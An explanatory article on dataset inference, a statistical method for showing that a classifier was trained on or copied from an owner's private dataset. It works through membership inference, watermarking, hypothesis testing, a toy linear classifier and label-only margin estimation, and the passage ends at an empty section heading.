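# Dataset inference: testing whether a model was trained on a given dataset

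## The question and the parties to it

Dataset inference is a statistical test of whether a machine-learning model learned from a particular dataset as a whole, either directly or by copying a model trained on it. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proposed it in *Dataset Inference* to settle disputes over who owns a model.

Suppose a company photographs damaged machine parts for several years and pays engineers to label each picture with the type of fault. It trains a model to name the fault in a new photograph and sells online access to the model. Months later, a rival offers a service that does the same job about equally well. The rival may have collected its own photographs, or it may have used the company's work without permission. The company wants evidence that a third party would accept. Similar performance is not such evidence, because two honest firms working on the same problem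 should end up with similar models.

The company here is the owner, its photographs are the suspect set, and the rival's model is the suspect model. If the rival did its own work, the suspect model is an independent model. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes a similar decision for a related technique, where the suspect model is either pirated or trained from scratch by others without access to the owner's model. In dataset inference, an independent model must also have been trained without the owner's data.

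### How a rival can gain from the data

The rival may have taken the dataset itself, through an insider or by ignoring the terms of an academic-only release. It can then train a model of a different design on the same photographs, so the two models share no weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

The rival may instead have taken the model. This can also happen through an insider, or because the owner published the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use. In this case the rival never sees a photograph from the suspect set. It can disguise the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on other data, or by using it as the teacher of a new model.

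The rival may also have had only a paying customer's access. It sends its own pictures to the owner's service, records the answers, and trains a model on the pairs. Researchers call this model extraction. It is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude language models. The three had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic bases its attribution largely on network addresses and request metadata, which are evidence of who sent the queries. An owner without such logs can examine only the suspect model.

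In *Is this model mine?*, a blog post on their method, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot argue that no owner can close off all these routes. A rival with the data or the weights already has everything it needs. A company that sells its model's answers has to accept queries, and a rival can make its queries look ordinary and spread them over many addresses. Owners are therefore left with detecting a copy after it has been made.

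How much the owner can see of the suspect model depends on how the rival offers it, not on how the rival obtained it. A public service may return only a label, the name of the fault, or it may also return a score for each possible label, showing how strongly the model favours it. The owner usually cannot get the weights unless the rival has published them or a neutral arbitrator, such as a court, obliges both sides to open their models. With the weights, the owner can calculate how a small change to any pixel would shift the output. If the service returns only labels, the owner has to send altered pictures and see when the label changes. Querying the model also reveals some of the owner's private photographs to the rival, because the owner uses them for the test.

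### What training leaves behind

Maini and colleagues' central observation is that every stolen copy of a model contains some information from the owner's training data, however the thief obtained the copy. The model is valuable largely because of what it learned from that data, so a useful copy must reproduce some of what it learned. The owner also holds the original data and knows exactly which examples to use to test a suspected copy, an advantage the thief cannot remove.

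A 2024 dispute involved a crude form of dataset inference. Researchers at Tsinghua University had scanned and annotated a collection of ancient bamboo slips but never published the result. Llama 3-V, a model built by two Stanford students and a third developer, could still read the slips and made the same errors as the Tsinghua team's model, Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua told Xinhua in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. The students apologised, conceded that their architecture was "very similar" and took the model down, according to SCMP's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. Few owners have data this distinctive. A model that never saw an owner's photographs of cracked bearings can still recognise a cracked bearing, because cracked bearings look much alike. The owner of ordinary photographs therefore needs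 subtler evidence than the model's ability to do the task.

The 2021 paper looks for the trace in the geometry of a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them (three per pixel), so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the border between regions is called the decision boundary. Adding a little noise to a picture deep inside the "crack" region doesn't change its label, but the same noise may change the label of a picture near the boundary to "corrosion". A picture's distance from the boundary is its prediction margin.

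Training affects these distances because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples, and no other examples directly influence the adjustment. A model that does better on its training examples than on fresh examples from the same source is overfitted, and developers have many techniques for keeping the gap small. Memorisation is related but concerns particular examples. A model memorises a picture when it retains something specific to that picture, beyond the pattern the picture shares with others. In the extreme form, the model can reproduce the example itself. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes language models and image generators that do this under repeated prompting. Dataset inference assumes only a weak kind of memorisation, in which the training examples tend to be slightly further from the border than they otherwise would be.

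### Membership inference

Researchers were already using such differences to test individual examples. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined membership inference as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. They were concerned about privacy, since knowing that a patient's record was used to train a model about a particular disease can reveal that the patient has the disease.

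The attacker can query the model but cannot look inside it. It first trains several "shadow models" on similar data, so it knows which records each one learned from. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on records they trained on from their outputs on other records, and applies that classifier to the target model's output on the record in question. The attack reached a median accuracy of 94% on models trained by Google's service and 74% on models trained by Amazon's, with 10,000 retail records per model and default settings.

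Those training sets were small, and overfitting makes the task easier. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, made the link to overfitting precise in several settings and found that a rule with a single cut-off was nearly as accurate as the shadow-model attack. Stronger attacks since then have needed a lot of computation. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that the leading ones train hundreds of shadow models, and propose an attack that needs less computation. In *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) tested representative attacks against a list of realistic conditions and judged them a weak threat to privacy.

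When membership attacks are weak, the patient's privacy is safer, but an owner can't rely on them to test pictures one at a time. Dataset inference uses the same signal for a different purpose. A membership attacker is an outsider who wants to learn about the data, while the owner already has the data and wants to learn about the model. The owner can also test many examples and combine the results.

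### Watermarks, the older alternative

Before 2021, most work on proving ownership relied on watermarks. In the common version, the owner trains its model to give pre-arranged answers to a secret set of inputs, then sends those inputs to the suspect model and counts how often the same answers come back. *DeepTracer* (2025) needs only the suspect model's labels for this check. It calls a model stolen if the pre-arranged answers come back more than 20% of the time, a threshold chosen by comparing many watermarked and clean models. Other schemes hide the mark in the model's weights or scores.

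*Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists three drawbacks of watermarking: an owner cannot add a watermark to copies of a model already released without one, retraining can remove the watermark, and making a model learn material unrelated to its task may reduce its accuracy. The watermark may also fail to carry over when a rival copies the model by querying it. The secret inputs do not resemble the task's ordinary data, so a rival who sends ordinary pictures may never elicit the pre-arranged answers, and the copy would then not learn them.

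*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020), by Jia, Choquette-Choo and Papernot, addressed this problem. The method makes the model use the same internal features for the watermark as for the task, so that a copy that loses the watermark also does worse at the task. The watermark survived extraction in their experiments, but a year later Maini and colleagues, including Papernot, counted the method among those that sacrifice some performance for robustness. The problem remains unsolved for some kinds of watermark. *MeMark* (2026), which marks the internal states of a type of network modelled on biological neurons, does not cover the case of a new model trained only on the original's outputs. It also describes how a dishonest claimant could inspect someone else's published model and pick a secret key that fits it. To rule this out, a claimant must have committed to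 its key beforehand.

Maini and colleagues therefore wanted a test that works on the model as it is, so that the owner doesn't have to foresee a theft or sacrifice accuracy to prepare for one. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, 2022) classifies the resulting method as a fingerprinting technique, meaning one that relies on traits the model already has rather than on a mark someone added.

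### The vocabulary of a statistical test

Dataset inference ends in a hypothesis test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains such tests with a small example. A student claims to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. An experimenter prepares five cups, tossing a coin to decide the order in each, and the student gets all five right.

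The null hypothesis is the explanation that the test is meant to rule out. Here, it is that the student is guessing and has a chance of one half on each cup. The p-value is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For five correct answers it is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. For four correct answers it would be 6/32, or about 19%, because there are five ways to miss one cup and one way to miss none.

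The significance level is the cut-off for the p-value below which the experimenter rejects the null hypothesis, often 5% by convention. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the experimenter must set this level in advance, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data. With five cups and a level of 5%, the experimenter can reject the null hypothesis only if the score is perfect.

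Statistical power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a real effect of a given size exists. Suppose the student can taste the difference and is right nine times out of ten. The chance of a perfect score on five cups is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about four in ten such students would fail. Using more cups improves the test. With ten cups and a pass mark of nine, such a student passes about 74% of the time and a guesser about 1%.

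A p-value of 3% does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the student was guessing. If 1,000 students take the five-cup test, and 100 of them can judge a cup correctly nine times in ten while the rest guess, about 59 of the 100 will pass, and so will about 28 of the 900 guessers. Roughly a third of the students who pass will therefore be guessers. If only ten of the thousand had the skill, more than four fifths of those who passed would be guessers. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, including professional statisticians, and found misreadings of this kind in every group. The blog post by Maini and colleagues makes the same mistake by defining the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

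A small p-value also does not show why the data fit the null hypothesis poorly. Greenland and colleagues explain that the calculation rests on every assumption behind the experiment, any of which may be wrong. For example, if the milk-first cups were slightly paler, a student with good eyesight could pass the test without being able to taste the difference.

In the dispute over the machine parts, the null hypothesis is roughly that the suspect model behaves no differently on the owner's photographs than on a comparison set of similar photographs it has never seen. Rejecting this hypothesis for an independent model is a false positive, which means an honest company is wrongly accused. Failing to reject it for a copy is a false negative. The significance level is meant to limit false positives, and higher power makes false negatives rarer. Maini and colleagues prioritized limiting false positives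 because they expected a claim of ownership to lead to legal action. Their test can return a finding against the suspect model or "inconclusive", but it cannot clear a model.

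## Why a dataset can be tested when a single example cannot

The formal definition of dataset inference, given by Maini and colleagues in 2021, allows only those two verdicts. The owner has a private dataset, a suspect model, a significance level α and a maximum number of examples it may reveal, which limits how much private data the queries expose. The owner may accuse if it can prove, by a procedure with a false positive rate below α, that some part of its private knowledge was used to train the suspect model. Otherwise it must return "inconclusive".

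A second definition turns the task into a game. A coin toss decides whether the suspect model comes from the set of models trained on the owner's dataset or from the set trained on data from the same statistical source (distribution). The owner scores when the model was trained on its dataset and the test detects this. For the machine-parts company, the second set includes the model of an honest rival who photographed the same kinds of parts under the same conditions.

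The 2021 paper uses a classifier simple enough to solve by hand to explain why an owner could win this game when a membership attacker would struggle.

### The toy classifier

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) devised the original version of this setup for another purpose, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They wanted to show that a standard tool of learning theory can fail to explain why large models do well on new data. The setup has two labels, say "crack" (y = +1) and "corrosion" (y = −1), and each photograph is a list of K + D numbers.

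The first K numbers, x₁, are the signal. They equal y·u, where u is a fixed list of numbers, so every crack photograph has u in these places and every corrosion photograph has −u. The other D numbers, x₂, are noise. Each is drawn independently of the others and of the label, from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². In real photographs, this noise might be the lighting or scratches on the workbench.

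The classifier has one weight for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and answers "crack" if the total is positive:

f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

The dot between two lists stands for this multiply-and-add operation. A photograph's prediction margin is y·f(x). It is positive when the answer is right and proportional to the photograph's distance from the decision boundary.

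Training starts with every weight at zero and goes through the m training photographs once. At each photograph it moves the weights in the direction that raises that photograph's margin fastest, which for this classifier means adding y·x to them. In the signal part, y·x₁ is y·y·u, and this is always u because y·y = 1 for both labels. In the noise part, each photograph adds its own noise, with the sign of its label. After one pass the weights are

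w₁ = m·u

w₂ = y⁽¹⁾x₂⁽¹⁾ + y⁽²⁾x₂⁽²⁾ + … + y⁽ᵐ⁾x₂⁽ᵐ⁾

A perfect learner would have left w₂ at zero, since the noise carries no information about the label. This classifier has learned chance patterns in its training set. If the workbench happened to be slightly brighter in the photographs of cracks, the classifier now treats a brighter workbench as weak evidence of a crack.

### The gap that training leaves

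With these weights, the margin of any photograph is

y·f(x) = m‖u‖² + y·(w₂·x₂)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The first term is the same for every photograph, so all the variation comes from the second. For a fresh photograph, x₂ has no connection with w₂. The positive and negative products cancel on average, and the mean margin is m‖u‖².

For a training photograph, one of the m terms inside w₂ is that photograph's own noise. Multiplying the noise by itself gives a sum of D squares, which cannot cancel, and each square has mean σ². The mean margin on training photographs is therefore higher by Dσ² (Theorem 1 in the paper).

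Maini and colleagues work an example with D = 900 and m = 50,000, which they liken to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. If σ² = 1, the gap is 900. (The value of σ² cancels out of every detection rate below, so 1 is as good as any.)

### One photograph at a time

The other 49,999 photographs also contribute to w₂, and they push a given photograph's margin up or down at random. Each push has a standard deviation of σ²√D, or 30, and their sum has one of σ²√(mD), or about 6,700. The gap of 900 is only 13% of this variation between photographs. A larger training set increases the variation without changing the gap.

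The membership attacker of Theorem 2 has a single photograph, knows the distribution of the data and says "yes" if the margin is above some cut-off. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean, so that Φ(0) is one half. If half the photographs the attacker sees are training photographs, an attacker who sets the cut-off halfway between the two mean margins is right with probability Φ(½√(D/m)). This probability is 93% for a training set of 100 photographs, 69% for 900 and 52.7% for 50,000.

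Theorem 2 states a slightly different formula, Φ(√(D/2m)), which gives 53.8% in the worked example. This formula is the chance that a random training photograph has a larger margin than a random fresh one. The proof uses it as an upper limit on the attacker's success, and it gives a higher figure because a single cut-off can't reach that limit. The figure printed in the paper, 0.526, fits the halfway cut-off and not the stated formula. The discrepancy is harmless, since both numbers are close to one half and fall towards it as m grows.

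A cleverer rule than a cut-off would not help much either. The noise weights w₂ are m times the average of the training photographs' signed noise, so the attacker has to tell whether one record contributed to a published average. Membership attacks began with this problem, on genomic datasets in 2008. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, find that no attack succeeds, even with full knowledge of the population, unless the data has at least roughly as many dimensions as records. The threshold is higher if the publisher adds noise to the average.

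Above the threshold, by contrast, an attack can succeed. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that when there are more dimensions than records and the published average is accurate enough, an attack can identify at least one member with high probability while almost never flagging an outsider. The attack works however the publisher computed the average. The toy classifier, with 900 noise dimensions and 50,000 records, is far below the threshold this attack needs.

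Theorem 2 also assumes that the attacker knows the distribution exactly, which makes the attack easier. An attacker who has to learn about the population from samples may need many more samples than the model was trained on. Haghifam and colleagues prove this for cases where the attacker does not know how the features vary together.

Language models behave much as the theorem suggests. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) tested single texts by applying a simple cut-off to the model's error on each one. It found that, for a model of fixed size, these tests became harder as the training set grew, and that once the training set passed a certain size, they failed on the average example. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes an evaluation by Duan and colleagues in which the usual single-text tests did barely better than chance on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They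 attributed this partly to the models training about once on a very large body of text, which is also how the toy classifier learns.

### All the photographs at once

The owner is better placed than the attacker because it has m = 50,000 training photographs to test. In Theorem 3, it averages the suspect model's margin over all of them and over m fresh photographs, then subtracts the second average from the first. Averaging over 50,000 photographs divides the standard deviation by √50,000, from about 6,700 to about 30. Both averages are uncertain, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 42.

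The difference centres on 900 for a model trained on the owner's photographs and on zero for an independent model trained on 50,000 other photographs from the same source. A cut-off at 450 is more than ten standard deviations from either centre. In general, the verdict is right with probability Φ(√D/(2√2)), so for D = 900 the chance of an error is about 10⁻²⁶.

The formula no longer contains the size of the training set. The noise in each margin grows in proportion to √m, but averaging over the owner's m photographs reduces it by the same factor. Maini and colleagues conclude that dataset inference, unlike membership inference, does not get harder as the training set grows and overfitting declines.

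That conclusion holds only if the owner tests its whole training set. The definition caps the number of examples the owner may reveal, and the paper's main result is that 50 are enough. Theorem 3 assumes that this cap equals the size of the training set, which is easy to miss because the paper uses m for the cap in the definition and for the training set size in the theorems.

### When the owner reveals only some

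Szyller separates the two numbers, writing k for the examples revealed. The difference between the averages still centres on Dσ² for a copy and on zero for an independent model, but its standard deviation is now σ²√(2mD/k). With k = 50 in the worked example, this is about 1,340, which is larger than the gap of 900. If the owner keeps the cut-off at 450, the false positive rate is

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

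or about 37%. With k = 1, the owner has no more to go on than a membership attacker. Szyller also gives a harsher case with D = 10, where the rate is 31% even if the owner reveals 10,000 of its 50,000 examples. By the same formula, revealing all 50,000 would still leave it at 13%.

The 37% chance of accusing an honest company, which would rule the method out, depends on where the owner puts the cut-off. Szyller follows the proof of Theorem 3 in choosing the cut-off that minimizes the average of the two error rates, which is the halfway point regardless of how many examples the owner reveals. An owner who follows the definition has to fix the false positive rate first, and the hypothesis test in the real procedure aims to do that. At α = 0.01, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above zero, so it rises when the owner reveals fewer examples. With 50 examples, it is about 3,100 instead of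 450.

An independent model now crosses the cut-off 1% of the time. But a copy's difference centres on 900, so it also rarely reaches the cut-off of 3,100. The test catches a copy with probability Φ(√(kD/2m) − 2.33), or about 5%. The test still has too few examples, but this now causes missed copies instead of false accusations. The table compares the two cut-offs for D = 900 and m = 50,000.

| Examples revealed | Standard deviation of the difference (gap = 900) | False positives, cut-off halfway | Copies caught, false positives fixed at 1% |
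| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3,000 | 44% | 2% |
| 50 | 1,342 | 37% | 5% |
| 100 | 949 | 32% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 7% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 95 | about 1 in a million | nearly all |
| 50,000 | 42 | about 10⁻²⁶ | nearly all |

To catch 99% of copies at this level, an owner would have to reveal about 2,400 photographs. The number rises in proportion to m, so a training set ten times as large would require 24,000. The toy classifier therefore supports the claim that, for a given D, the owner must reveal a fixed share of the data, a weaker claim than "independent of the training set's size".

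Revealing more of the data is a problem because the method assumes they are private. Szyller points out that strict data protection laws require owners in healthcare or insurance to disclose as little as possible. A cryptographic technique called oblivious inference would let the owner query the suspect model without revealing the examples in readable form. But everyone involved would have to cooperate, including the accused, who would have to change their software.

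### Whether more noise dimensions would help

The formulas contain k and D only as a product, so a larger D can offset a smaller k. Szyller argues that an owner with few examples cannot realistically rely on this, because noise also makes the classifier less accurate. A new photograph gets the right label when the signal term, m‖u‖², outweighs the random contribution of the noise, which has standard deviation σ²√(mD). The accuracy is therefore Φ(m‖u‖² / (σ²√(mD))), which falls as D rises.

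Szyller's Lemma 3.2 assumes that the signal is weak, with ‖u‖ at most 1/√m, and that the noise is not too small, with σ² above 1/(10√m). Under these assumptions, accuracy cannot exceed Φ(10/√D). This limit is 99.92% for D = 10, but only 63% for the worked example's D = 900 and 62% for D = 1,000, which is barely a working classifier. If these assumptions held for real data, any classifier accurate enough to be worth stealing would have too few noise dimensions for the test to work.

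The first assumption is hard to defend as a description of data. It makes the signal's strength depend on the number of training examples, so cracks would become fainter as the company collected more photographs. Without this assumption, the difficulty largely disappears. In the original worked example, suppose u is only as long as the standard deviation of a single noise feature. The formula then gives an accuracy of Φ(√(m/D)), or Φ(7.5), so the classifier almost never errs despite the 900 noise dimensions.

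The 99.92% is also a best case, which requires noise right at the floor. To illustrate the lemma, Szyller takes 500 training examples and a variance of 0.0625, which is close to that of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small colour photographs) and about fourteen times the floor. The accuracy formula then gives at most 59% at D = 10, so the weak signal causes most of the loss in accuracy even when there is little noise.

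Nagarajan and Kolter used an equally weak signal in their original construction, but they set the noise variance at 32/D. The total noise therefore stays the same as D grows, and accuracy improves. Their D is also much larger than m, so by Theorem 2 an attacker could recognise single examples. Maini and colleagues adapted the construction to the opposite case, with far more examples than noise dimensions.

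So the lemma holds in the special case of the toy setting that Szyller describes, but it does not show that large D ruins accuracy in general. The objection about the number of examples is stronger. The error rates do not depend on ‖u‖ or σ, so they are the same however accurate the classifier is.

### Ten examples in a real network

The toy classifier shows how averaging many examples can reveal a shift much too small to see in one, provided that the shift goes the same way each time and the noise does not. But tests on real networks seemed to need far fewer examples than the toy classifier would suggest. In the toy classifier, a test at the 5% level with ten examples would catch about 9% of copies. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Maini and colleagues reported at least 95% confidence against most kinds of copy with only ten examples. Most copies reached the 1% level with fewer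 than 50 examples, and often with 20.

For a test on ten examples to succeed even half the time at that level, the gap would have to be about 74% of the ordinary variation between examples. In the toy classifier it is 13%. Raising it to 74% by adding noise dimensions would take about 27,000 of them, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 numbers.

One possible explanation is that the relevant count is the number of features a neural network computes from an image, rather than the number of pixels. Nagarajan and Kolter cite work showing that very wide networks behave, under some conditions, like linear classifiers applied to a much longer list of features. They conjecture that the weights of such a network also divide into a simple part that determines the prediction in most new cases and a remainder specific to the training set. Maini and colleagues also expect the signal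 to grow with the number of parameters, and treat the linear classifier as the harder case for their method.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found such a remainder in an experiment. They placed two classes of points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a wide two-layer network to separate them. As the training set grew from about 4,000 points to 65,000, errors on fresh points steadily declined. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network got all of these points wrong, even when there were 60,000 of them. It had bent its boundary so far away from each training point that the boundary lay beyond the other sphere, whereas around fresh points it usually lay correctly between the two spheres.

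Dataset inference looks for this kind of trace, which appeared here in a network with good accuracy and many more training points than input dimensions. But the data were artificial, and the experiment does not measure how many points an owner would need to test.

Repeated training may also widen the gap. The toy classifier sees each photograph once, and a second pass would only double its weights, since each photograph would add the same amount again. A network, by contrast, usually goes through the data many times, and each pass concentrates on the examples it still gets wrong or only just gets right, so the network can fit their peculiarities more closely.

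Language models, which see most of their text about once, need more examples. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested 20 collections of text, each with a training part and a held-out part. About 100 texts were enough to detect training for more than half of the collections, and 1,000 for all of them, at a lenient significance level of 0.1. Larger models gave stronger results from the same training data, which fits the idea that capacity plays the role of D. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) measures how much a model has leaked by the smallest number of examples needed to reject the null hypothesis at the 1% level.

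A difference between the suspect set and the comparison set that has nothing to do with training could also explain the ten-example results on images, since it can produce a tiny p-value from few examples. Szyller's experiments, in which the test also flagged independent neural networks, make this a serious possibility. The toy classifier cannot settle the matter, because its two sets come from exactly the same distribution and the owner calculates each margin directly from the formula. With a real network, the owner has to estimate the margin.

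## Measuring the prediction margin

Researchers use "margin" for three quantities. All three rank pictures in the same order when the classifier is linear and has two labels, but they can rank them differently in a neural network.

### Three meanings of "margin"

In the toy classifier, the margin is y·f(x). Dividing it by the length of the weight vector gives the picture's straight-line distance to the boundary, so a picture with a margin of 6 is 2 units away if the weight vector has length 3. The divisor is the same for every picture, so distance is proportional to margin. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, use this relation to argue that distance can substitute for a model's confidence when a service returns only labels.

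A network with ten labels produces ten scores for each picture. One definition of the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest of the other nine. This is the gap between the top two scores if the network classifies the picture correctly, and a negative number if it doesn't. *My submission to the MICO Challenge*, a contest entry on membership inference, includes a few lines of code that compute this margin. The dataset's owner can use this version only if they can see the scores.

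The third quantity is the distance from a picture to the decision boundary, which *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines as the length of the smallest change to the picture that makes its two highest scores tie. Nobody can calculate this distance exactly for a deep network. If a search finds a change that alters the label, the length of that change is only an upper bound on the distance.

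A picture with a large score gap can still lie close to the decision boundary, because its scores may change quickly as the picture changes. Suppose one picture has a gap of 8 that shrinks by 16 for each unit of change, and another has a gap of 2 that shrinks by 1. The first lies about half a unit from the boundary and the second about two units. A service can also distort its scores without moving the boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested MemGuard, a defence that does this. On Texas hospital records, it reduced the accuracy of a score-based membership attack from 84% to 50%, which is chance level. An attack that added noise to the records and observed the predicted labels stayed 80.3% accurate.

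Dataset inference measures distance. As *PATFinger* (2025) notes, this limits boundary-based methods to classifiers, and models without classes need some other score.

### Why training examples should lie further away

The training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, so even after the network classifies a training picture correctly, another training step can still raise that label's score and lower the others. Scores usually change gradually between nearby points, so the network also starts to assign the correct label to points slightly further from the picture, and the decision boundary recedes. A picture outside the training set benefits only if it resembles the training pictures. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) draws the same conclusion from models' higher confidence on their training data, arguing that it should take a larger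 alteration to change a model's prediction on a training example than on other examples.

Mickisch and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between training and test images in their average distance to the nearest boundary. They trained networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, and estimated the distance for 1,000 randomly chosen images after each pass through the data. For both training and test images, the average distance jumped during the first pass and then declined. They concluded that training does not push the boundary away from the training data, or at least not in every direction.

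Dataset inference needs only a difference between the two groups, so the decline alone would not harm it. Finding no difference would be a problem, but other researchers have found one. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, trained four kinds of network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 100 passes. They estimated each image's distance to the nearest boundary with HopSkipJump, a search that uses only the network's predicted labels. A random training image was farther from the boundary than a random test image 67% to 73% of the time, depending on the network. (The paper's introduction describes training images as closer to the boundary, the reverse of the rule its experiments use.) The two studies used different networks and search methods, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

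The figures from Xue and colleagues suggest that the gap in some real networks is large enough for a ten-example test to work fairly often. If the distances in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, 67% to 73% corresponds to a gap of about 60% to 86% of the standard deviation between images, and the test needs a gap of 74% to succeed half the time. However, a gap of this size would not usually give a p-value anywhere near 10⁻¹⁰ from ten examples, and Maini and colleagues report some that small.

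### MinGD

Maini and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the distance. MinGD requires the suspect model's weights. For a picture x and a chosen target label t, it looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model answer t:

minimise Δ(x, x + δ), subject to f(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

Here f gives the predicted label and Δ measures distance. The condition on the pixels keeps the altered picture a valid image. The owner can use the weights to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to move the picture toward the target label. The search takes small steps in that direction until the label changes or until it has taken 500 steps.

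The owner repeats the search with three measures of distance. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of the pixel changes, the ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change. If two pixels change by 0.3 and 0.4, these distances are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. A search under the ℓ₁ norm tends to change a few pixels by a lot, while one under the ℓ∞ norm tends to change many pixels slightly.

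Ten target labels and three norms give each picture thirty numbers, which Maini and colleagues call an embedding. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so the targets include the picture's own label, and a correctly classified picture needs no change to reach it. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels, the owner uses the ten to which the model assigns the highest probabilities.

### Blind Walk

Blind Walk needs only the model's labels. The owner draws a random noise value for every pixel value in the picture, then adds this same pattern repeatedly until the label changes or the walk reaches 50 steps. The distance covered is one estimate of the margin.

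A single walk may head away from the nearest boundary, so the owner takes ten walks with each of three kinds of noise, which again gives thirty numbers. Uniform noise draws each change evenly from a fixed range, Gaussian noise makes mostly small changes, and Laplace noise makes very large changes more often than Gaussian noise does. The owner measures uniform walks with the ℓ∞ norm, Gaussian walks with ℓ₂ and Laplace walks with ℓ₁. Each norm suits its noise. For example, all Gaussian patterns with the same ℓ₂ norm are equally likely, as are all Laplace patterns with the same ℓ₁ norm.

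Suppose the machine-parts company takes three Gaussian walks from each of four photographs, and every step has an ℓ₂ length of 0.4. On the first walk from the first photograph, the rival's service returns "crack" for 13 steps and "corrosion" at the 14th, so the distance is 14 × 0.4 = 5.6. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Photograph | Steps until the label changed | Distances | Mean distance |
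| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect set, first | 14, 21, 19 | 5.6, 8.4, 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Suspect set, second | 30, 36, 33 | 12.0, 14.4, 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Comparison set, first | 9, 16, 11 | 3.6, 6.4, 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Comparison set, second | 27, 22, 29 | 10.8, 8.8, 11.6 | 10.4 |

The average distance from the boundary is 10.2 for the suspect set and 7.6 for the comparison set. But the second comparison photograph lies further from the boundary than the first suspect photograph, so a membership attacker with a single cut-off would get at least one of these two wrong. The actual procedure passes all thirty numbers to the confidence regressor, a small model that combines them into one score, rather than averaging the distances directly.

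If the owner records every unfinished walk as 50 steps, a picture whose label would change at step 60 looks the same as one whose label would change at step 200. The MICO contest entry also records unfinished walks at the step limit, which it sets at 100, and it uses ten Gaussian directions. It took second place on the contest's CIFAR-10 track, but the Blind Walk contributed little. For networks trained without privacy protection, the score gap was the fourth most useful of the entry's 26 measurements, and the Blind Walk was not in the top nine. The entrant was judging single examples and had the models' weights, but the ranking suggests that an owner who can see undistorted scores should use them as well as the Blind Walk.

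### The cost of measuring

Maini and colleagues needed fewer than 30,000 queries to run Blind Walk on 100 examples, or about 300 per example. If each step takes one query, the thirty walks for each example averaged at most ten steps. If every walk had run to the step limit, the total would have been 150,000 queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues quoted a 2020 price of about 10 cents per thousand queries for a commercial service, at which 30,000 queries would cost $3. In the experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, the label-only search for the nearest boundary needed more queries, about 2,500 per example, to do as well as a search with gradients.

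The owner can also reduce the number of queries by taking fewer walks. Maini and colleagues found that ten numbers per example were enough to reach the 1% level against most kinds of copy. Going from thirty walks to ten cuts the queries by two thirds, although they describe the reduction as one third. Beyond ten numbers per example, adding a new example improved the test much more than measuring an old one further. Copies trained entirely on synthetic inputs did not follow this pattern consistently.

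The reason is that two sources of variation affect the average distance. Photographs differ from each other, with variance a, and walks from the same photograph differ too, with variance b. The average over n photographs with r walks each has variance

a/n + b/(nr)

More walks reduce only the second term. If a and b are equal and the owner has 15 photographs, going from ten walks per photograph to thirty lowers the variance by 6%. Using the extra queries on 30 more photographs instead, with ten walks each, lowers it by two thirds. But each new photograph reveals more private data, so an owner with few to spare may still prefer the extra walks.

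### Average distance and nearest distance

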